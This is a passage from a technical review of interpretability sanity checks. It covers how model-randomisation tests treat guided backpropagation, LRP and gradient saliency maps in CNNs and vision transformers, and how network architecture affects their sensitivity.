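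This is a fair objection to tests that randomise a single layer inside the network. It is weaker against the cascade, which begins by randomising the output weights. Hedström and colleagues found that this first step alone reduced the ImageNet accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about 0.001, which is chance level.

The most general part of the argument concerns large activations. Random weights have no tendency to favour small activations, so large ones usually still dominate the next layer. Take a set $L$ of activations that are all at least $K$ times as large as those in another set $S$, and multiply all of them by normal random weights with mean zero. If the sum for $L$ is positive, the probability that the sum for $S$ is at least as large is at most

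$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right),$$

where $|L|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of activations in the sets. For 100 large activations, 400 small ones and $K = 10$, this is about 6%. Binder and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them rather low. They conclude that regions with large activations should dominate a map both before and after randomisation.

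The argument extends from activations to saliency maps only if an input that contributes more to a unit also receives a larger score. Binder and colleagues prove this property for gradient times input, for one family of LRP rules and for Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of sharing credit. Guided backpropagation lacks it. For example, if activations of 10 and 1 feed a unit through weights of 1 and 5, they contribute 10 and 5, but guided backpropagation sends them signals in the ratio 1 to 5.

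In wide random layers, guided signals tend to follow the activations, but backward rectification causes this. The plain gradient passes through the same units with the same forward masks, yet its signal stays mostly noise. Preserved activations alone therefore can't explain why guided maps survive randomisation and gradient maps do not. Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which started signals from only the smallest positive activations, also supports this conclusion.

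Binder and colleagues are right that a good test should allow for some similarity between the maps. They suggest counting only pixels to which the lower layers respond and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, though they admit that both are hard to define in general. But shared blank areas do not justify a nearly identical map. The gradient describes exactly how a logit responds to small changes in the pixels. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the gradient map's signed correlation with the original fell to about zero when the top layers were randomised, so the function had changed, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

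### Two repairs

Hedström and colleagues propose two new versions of the test. The first, Smooth MPRT, reduces the influence of noise by averaging the maps from many copies of an image, each with random noise added. It then compares the average for the trained network with the average for the randomised one. They recommend 50 noisy copies because the results changed little beyond that number.

Averaging made the gradient-based methods score worse, because their maps before and after randomisation became more similar. The scores of guided backpropagation and the z+ rule barely changed. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the difference.

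Smooth MPRT is slower than the original MPRT, and it tests an averaged map that users don't normally see. It also makes the gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which already averages over noisy copies of the input.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, does not compare maps with each other. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of the trained network's map $e$ and of the map $\hat e$ after all weights have become random, and reports the relative increase:

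$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i .$$

The complexity is the entropy of a histogram of pixel scores, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Hedström and colleagues used $B = 100$ bins. They reason that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be more disordered.

With four bins, if 70% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If the pixels spread evenly over the bins after randomisation, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the score is the relative increase, 0.47. A program that always outputs the same kind of noise scores about zero, so noise no longer guarantees a good result.

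The rankings changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad under Efficient MPRT, contrary to the original finding. Random maps, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, consistently ranked lower than under the original test, though LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad fell slightly below them in some settings. No method was best on every dataset and network.

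Guided backpropagation's higher ranking under Efficient MPRT does not show that it is sensitive to the upper layers, because the test randomises the lower layers too, and guided maps depend on those. The score also ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling a map's pixels would destroy the picture but leave its entropy unchanged, so a map could change completely and still score zero.

Hedström and colleagues also compared two orders of randomisation. Starting from the input instead of the output made every method look more sensitive. The difference was notable for guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomisation started from the output. They prefer the new order because it disrupts more of the network's computation, but note that it needs further validation. For guided backpropagation, starting from the input shows only that the map depends on the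 lower layers. Using this order in place of the old one would hide the defect that the old one reveals, which is how little the map depends on the upper layers.

Hedström and colleagues judged the tests by making small and large changes to images and networks. A reliable test's scores and rankings should stay stable under small changes and shift under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three versions of the randomisation test scored between 0.52 and 0.74. One of the repaired versions scored higher than the original in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, but in one case only by 0.651 to 0.650.

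### Which conclusions hold

A similarity score does not measure faithfulness. Adding noise improves the score, and changing the normalisation, the similarity measure or the order in which layers are randomised can change how methods rank. Passing the test is also not enough to show that a method is faithful, since random noise passes.

The claim that a saliency method must pass the randomisation test still holds, and several critics endorse it. Binder and colleagues accept the score as a binary test of whether randomisation affects a map at all, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores randomisation. But a map has to change only if the randomisation changes how the output depends on the input, and any verdict must be stated for particular layers. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation,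 changed to some degree with randomisation, so every method passed the binary test. That result applies to the network as a whole, and a method can pass while being almost completely insensitive to the upper layers.

Class insensitivity does not depend on randomised weights. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate science, tests sensitivity to the class and to the weights separately, using a network that assigns temperature maps to decades. Its random-logit test changes only the decade to be explained, while its weight test adds noise to the network's parameters.

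None of the objections explains why guided backpropagation is insensitive to class. Its maps for different classes come from the intact network, not an artificial one, and noise cannot give them a similarity close to 1. Both classes share the same activations, which justifies some overlap, but the same is true of gradient maps, which differ far more between classes. The only class-specific part of the guided backpropagation maps is the faint remainder that Gu and Tresp recovered by subtraction.

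A class comparison tests only the very top of the network. CSC provides similar evidence for the other upper layers, also without changing any weights.

### How recent work uses the test

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 treat the test as one check among many. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, one of which is weight randomisation. Sarpong and Commey call both of the original randomisation tests "necessary, not sufficient". They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. Among other things, studies would report the result of at least one of the two tests, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and whether the maps are signed, absolute or normalised. These requirements address much of the criticism, though Sarpong and Commey present the checklist only as a proposal.

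Sarpong and Commey's entry for guided backpropagation is less careful. It marks the method as failing both tests and cites only the 2018 paper, but in that paper guided maps did change after training on shuffled labels. They also write that a failed check implies the map does not depend on what the model has learned. This is too broad for guided backpropagation, because its maps depend on the lower layers, which also learn.

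*Playing the Network Backward* finds that randomisation changes the backward calculation even when the maps look alike, but concludes that the maps themselves still fail.

Studies that apply the test differ in what they randomise. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), whose method explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart, randomised layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. In all three orders, the rank correlation between the new and original maps stayed between −0.10 and 0.30 for the first three steps. Reporting results for all three orders would expose a method like guided backpropagation, whose maps depend on one end of the network and hardly on the other.

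*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the test as a graded score, despite the criticism. It randomises ten randomly chosen layers and subtracts the absolute correlation between the old and new maps from 1. It treats a higher score as a sign of greater dependence on the learned weights. Pure noise would score close to 1, and a map whose signs all flipped would score 0.

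*GNN-VIEW* (October 2026), which explains graph-based weather models, includes better controls. It randomises all weights at once, using five seeds, and compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps and with the input. It also compares the random models' maps with each other and with the input, to measure how much similarity arises without training. These controls would suit guided backpropagation, whose maps resemble the image even in an untrained network. But because they randomise every layer together, they could not separate the effect of the upper layers from that of the lower ones.

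## Which architectures are most affected, and whether depth is the cause

For guided backpropagation and similar methods, a layer's distance from the pixels clearly matters, while the total number of layers in the network matters much less. The common claim that these methods fail on deep networks could refer to either kind of depth. In VGG-16, random weights in the lowest layer damaged the guided map more than random weights near the top, and the trained weights of the top five layers contributed almost nothing. Very shallow networks show the same behaviour.

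### Shallow networks

Nie and colleagues obtained similar, recognisable pictures of the input from a random network with a single convolutional layer and from a random VGG-16. They judged these pictures by eye, but the averages behind their theorem can also be used to estimate class sensitivity.

Suppose a random network has $N$ filters with $m$ weights each, and $k$ patches overlap at every pixel. For two classes with independent output weights, the cosine between the guided maps works out as roughly

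$$\frac{\pi m + kN}{\pi^2 m + kN}.$$

For the 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels that Nie and colleagues used, this gives 0.78. With eight filters the value would be 0.36, and it approaches 1 as the number of filters grows. The expected cosine between two gradient maps is zero in all these cases. A single layer can therefore make the guided maps of two classes look alike if it is wide enough.

Depth seems to play a larger role under the z+ rule. Each further non-negative matrix brings the signals closer to one direction, so an upper layer loses influence with every layer between it and the pixels. But Sixt and colleagues also tested a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer for ten classes. Under the z+ rule, two random signals started at the top of this network had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 at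 the bottom. In a simulated chain of non-negative matrices with the layer widths of VGG-16, seven multiplications made the columns identical to within rounding error.

The two sets of results concern different backpropagation rules. Nie and colleagues studied what a guided map contains, while Sixt and colleagues measured how closely signals align. The results are compatible because both effects grow with the width of the layers as well as their number. Averaging over many units suppresses whatever is specific to one class, so a few wide layers can have the same effect as many narrow ones. Adding layers strengthens the effect, but a network can show it without being deep.

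For guided backpropagation, most of the evidence from shallow networks comes from ones with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues reported insensitivity on trained MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers, but those results predate their correction. The z+ rule has better evidence from trained networks, including AlexNet, which has eight weight layers.

Recurrent networks apply the same layer at every step of a sequence, so their effective depth grows with the length of the input. Sixt and colleagues expect positive-only rules to converge in these networks too, but they did not measure it.

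### Local connections

Nie and colleagues tested how much small filters contribute to sharp guided maps by replacing the convolutional layer with a fully connected one, in which each hidden unit receives the whole image. With 4,096 hidden units, guided backpropagation produced only noise. They then shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and increased the number of hidden units to 70,000. The map improved but was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

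Comparing 64 filters with 70,000 hidden units exaggerates the difference, because each filter produces many hidden units. Moving 64 filters across a 224-pixel image in steps of two pixels gives about 760,000 units. According to the error formula for random networks, the noise depends on the number of hidden units per input value. This ratio is about 5 in the convolutional network and 5.7 in the fully connected one, so the formula predicts similar noise, 1.4 and 1.3 times the signal respectively. The convolutional picture also had 12 times as many pixels, which probably made it easier to recognise.

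The calculation suggests that local connections help mainly by providing many hidden units with few weights. The convolutional layer has about 9,400 weights, compared with 860 million in the fully connected one. Convolutional networks are still the most likely to produce convincing pictures, because nobody would build a fully connected layer that large.

A guided map can be noisy without being sensitive to the class. In a fully connected layer, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is the number of input values. The formula for the cosine between two classes then gives 0.57 for the network with 70,000 units, about the same as for 64 filters, and 0.32 for the network with 4,096 units and the full-size image. The second network's maps show no recognisable image, but its maps for two classes are still more similar than two gradient maps would be.

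### Max-pooling

Nie and colleagues also added a max-pooling layer to their random convolutional network. The DeconvNet map changed from noise to a picture of the input. The gradient map remained noise, and the guided map remained a picture of the input.

Pooling can substitute for the forward mask because it sends the backward signal to an active unit whenever the window contains one. If each window has four independent units, each active half the time, all four are inactive in only one window in 16. Neighbouring units respond to similar patches, so the true share of windows with no active unit is probably higher.

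Pooling is still an imperfect mask. Some signals reach inactive units, and some active units receive no signal because a neighbour had a larger activation. Adding filters does not remove these errors, so DeconvNet cannot recover the image perfectly even in a very wide network. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in its maps.

The architecture therefore affects DeconvNet more than it affects guided backpropagation. Neither method explains the class in these random networks, but with pooling, DeconvNet produces maps that look convincing, as guided backpropagation does.

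### VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3

Sixt and colleagues computed the CSC separately at each position in the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and reported the median. A value near 1 therefore means that the mix of channels at a typical position is almost fixed. The signal from the upper layers could still make some positions brighter than others, depending on how the network connects them.

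With 1×1 filters, each position converges separately, while larger filters carry signals between positions. Three consecutive 3×3 convolutions connect each position to a 7×7 window. In the last stage of ResNet-50, this window is as large as the grid, so a signal from the centre can reach every position, and signals from opposite corners meet in the middle. The last convolutional block of VGG-16 also has three 3×3 convolutions, but its grid is 14×14, so the window covers only a quarter of it. Both networks have larger grids in lower layers, where a small filter covers a smaller share of the grid.

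In VGG-16, distant positions mix most in the three fully connected layers. Under a positive-only rule, the signals converge there across the entire image, before they reach the convolutions. This is why using signed LRP in these layers makes the brightness of each region depend partly on the class.

The same repair achieves much less on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Global average pooling sits between that layer and the last convolutional layer, and it averages each channel over all 49 positions. Every position therefore receives the same vector in the backward pass of the gradient or guided backpropagation. The choice of class determines the weights of the 2,048 channels in this vector, but it can't make them vary across the image. The lowest fully connected layer of VGG-16, by contrast, can send a different vector to each position.

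Global average pooling alone does not remove class information. Grad-CAM uses the class's channel weights and multiplies them by the activations, which vary by location. The class information is lost when the backpropagation rule in the convolutional layers also forces the channels into an almost fixed mix.

ResNet-50 also has skip connections, so the backward signal of a block is the sum of an unchanged copy of the incoming signal and the signal from the block's own layers. The unchanged copy slows convergence. Suppose a block's own layers would merge all signals in one step, as the matrix [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] does. If we average this matrix with the identity, the cosine similarity between the signals that start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.6 after one block, 0.88 after two and 0.97 after three. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the signals can still converge. Guided backpropagation also rectifies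 the signal on the skip path, because ResNet-50 applies a ReLU after each addition.

The LRP rule with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged more strongly on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. ResNet-50 is deeper, but the two networks also differ in their skip connections, normalisation, pooling and number of fully connected layers, so this comparison cannot show whether depth is the cause.

Nie and colleagues also computed guided maps for a trained and a random ResNet-50. The results were generally similar to those for VGG-16, except for a grid-like texture that made the pictures worse. Nie and colleagues suspect that the skip connections cause this texture. It may come from the 1×1 convolution on the skip path wherever the network halves its resolution. That convolution has a stride of 2, so its backward signal reaches only one position in four.

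Inception v3 has global average pooling but no skip connections, and its guided backpropagation maps are also insensitive to the upper layers, according to the corrected results of Adebayo and colleagues. This insensitivity therefore appears with and without skip connections, and with one fully connected layer or three, so none of these features can be a necessary cause. All three networks have many ReLUs, where guided backpropagation removes negative signals.

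### Why plain gradients become noisy

Plain gradients also get worse with depth, but in a different way. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that as ReLU networks without skip connections get deeper, the gradients for different inputs become almost unrelated. When the input changes gradually, the gradient resembles white noise. With skip connections, the gradients lose their correlation much more slowly as depth increases.

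A rough calculation shows how quickly the gradients for two images can separate. Each forward mask keeps half of the units. If the images have unrelated patterns of active units, only half of the units kept for one are also kept for the other. In a wide random network, the cosine between two backward signals that start out identical therefore halves at every layer, falling to about 0.00002 after 16 layers. If half of the signal's variance bypasses each block through a skip connection, the cosine falls by only a quarter per block and is still 0.01 after 16 blocks. Similar images share more active units, so their gradients separate more slowly.

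This comparison uses different images with the weights held fixed, whereas the layer randomisation test changes the weights for a single image. For a fixed image, the lower layers process the gradient signal linearly. A wide random network will turn an unrelated signal from the upper layers into an unrelated pattern of noise at the pixels.

A noisy gradient map can be highly sensitive to the upper layers. It is hard to read because it responds to small changes in the image as well as to the weights. Guided maps are easy to read partly because they suppress most of the signal's variation from the upper layers. Noise also lowers similarity scores in randomisation tests, so a deeper network can appear more sensitive simply because its gradient maps are noisier.

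### Guided backpropagation in transformers

Guided backpropagation is a rule for ReLUs, but many vision transformers use another activation function, GELU. It multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(t) = t\,\Phi(t), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(t) = \Phi(t) + t\,\varphi(t).$$

Here $\Phi$ is this probability and $\varphi$ is the normal density. The slope is 1.08 at $t = 1$, 0.5 at $t = 0$ and −0.08 at $t = -1$. A GELU therefore has no clear division between active and inactive units, and it can turn a positive backward signal into a negative one.

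A programmer has to choose how to define guided backpropagation in such a network. They could set negative signals to zero at each GELU and then multiply by its slope, treat the GELU as a ReLU in the backward pass, or modify only the ReLUs. Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch, modifies only ReLU modules. If a transformer contains only GELUs, Captum therefore returns the plain gradient, labeled as guided backpropagation. If this map changes with the class, the change reflects the gradient and isn't evidence about backward rectification.

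A standard vision transformer might preserve more class information than ResNet-50, even with rectification at every GELU. Its GELUs are inside the blocks, and no activation function follows the addition at the skip connection, so negative signals can travel down the skip path unchanged. This is a prediction from the architecture, and a class comparison or CSC measurement with a clearly stated GELU rule could test it.

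### LRP in transformers

LRP does not depend on ReLUs, but other parts of a transformer cause difficulties for it. Layer normalisation rescales a patch's features by their own mean and spread, and attention mixes features from different patches, with weights that a softmax computes from the image. *Playing the Network Backward* explains that both break the principle that the scores in each layer add up to the logit.

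Some LRP variants hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed after the forward pass and send relevance only through the values, the features that attention mixes. The AttnLRP variant also sends relevance back through the softmax to the features that determined the attention weights. On ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* obtained a localisation score of 0.711 with fixed attention and 0.624 with the ordinary gradient through the attention block.

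Fixed attention weights form a non-negative matrix, since a softmax never produces negative numbers. This matrix connects all patches at once, unlike a small convolutional filter, and by itself would tend to make signals from different patches more alike. Signed value weights and skip connections work against this, so the theorem for the z+ rule does not determine the result. The 2026 randomisation test on ViT-B/16 does not settle the question either, because its LRP similarity figures come from a network with all weights random and do not isolate the upper layers.

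*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate problem in the upper layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. It compares LRP scores with the change in the logit when each word of a film review is removed in turn. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for a rule that skips the softmax. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and upper layers.

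You et al. suggest two reasons why AttnLRP's softmax rule can give inaccurate scores. When attention is nearly uniform, the rule spreads relevance evenly even if none of the words matters. It also relies on a linear approximation, which can miss the large effect of removing a word. Inaccurate scores do not show that the upper layers have no influence on them. You et al. did not randomise weights, and AttnLRP did slightly better than the simpler rule in one of their tests that removed words in order of importance.

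They also showed that LRP scores can depend on how a program groups its multiplications. Suppose the output is $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$ and each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two factors. Computing $(2\cdot3)\cdot4$ gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $2\cdot(3\cdot4)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. When two softmax-free attention networks computed the same function in different orders, their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Differences between architectures can therefore change an LRP map even when the function is the same.

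Some transformers do use ReLUs. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, tested one with two transformer blocks and about 250,000 weights on small medical images. After randomizing every weight, Angelakis found that the Integrated Gradients maps had an average cosine of 0.63 with the originals. Maps from a scoring layer built into the network had a cosine of 0.96, even though the rank correlation of their patches was negative and the top tenth of the patches overlapped hardly more than by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine because they share a large constant part, so the 0.96 alone doesn't show that the maps ignored the weights. Angelakis used only four images from each of seven datasets for this check, and tested neither guided backpropagation nor LRP.

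### Model size

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compares networks of different sizes within the same family. Its scores below measure how much the saliency maps change when ten layers are randomised. A higher score means a larger change. Each score is an average over three training runs, with 32 photographs of pets per run.

| Smaller and larger network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
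|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 0.79 and 0.89 | 0.69 and 0.80 | 0.62 and 0.58 |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 | 0.73 and 0.74 | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.53 and 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 | 0.83 and 0.79 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.69 and 0.57 |

Size has no consistent effect. The gradient maps changed more in the larger ResNet, by about the same amount in the DenseNets, and slightly less in the larger transformer. Ten layers are more than half of the 18 weight layers in ResNet-18 but only a tenth of those in ResNet-101, so the larger change in ResNet-101 is surprising if the score measures only dependence on the weights. Noisier gradients in the deeper network could partly explain it.

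Pretraining had a larger effect than size. For ResNet-50, starting training from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised the gradient score from 0.85 to 0.998 and the Grad-CAM score from 0.59 to 0.90. Comparing a small network with a large one can therefore mislead if only one was pretrained.

Larger networks also did not reliably produce maps that better matched the marked objects or diseased areas. Out of 90 statistical comparisons between sizes, 48 showed no significant difference, and the largest network was best in only 11. All these results are for gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and a method that shuffles image patches, so they do not show how guided backpropagation or LRP changes with model size.

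### Sensitivity by architecture

In the table, a mixed LRP rule means signed LRP in the fully connected layers and a positive-leaning rule in the convolutional ones.

| Architecture | Rule | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One random convolutional layer | Guided backpropagation | Produces a picture of the input despite random weights |
| One random convolutional layer | DeconvNet | Noise without max-pooling, a picture of the input with it |
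| One random fully connected layer | Guided backpropagation | Noise with 4,096 units, a poor picture with 70,000 |
| Six-layer CIFAR-10 network | z+ | Random signals from the top become almost identical |
| VGG-16 | Guided backpropagation | Very low for the class and the upper layers |
| VGG-16 | Mixed LRP | The upper layers can change the brightness of regions |
| ResNet-50 | Guided backpropagation, z+ | Very low for the class and the upper layers |
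| ResNet-50 | Mixed LRP | Even control over regions largely disappears |
| Inception v3 | Guided backpropagation | Very low for the upper layers, clear for the lower ones |
| VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception v3 | Plain gradient | Clear for the upper layers, but the maps are noisy |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP with positive contributions counted double | Rank correlation of 0.454 after all weights became random |
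| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 | Plain gradient | Change scores of 0.83 and 0.79 after ten layers became random |
| Transformer with only GELUs | Guided backpropagation | Depends on the definition; same as the plain gradient if the program modifies only ReLUs |
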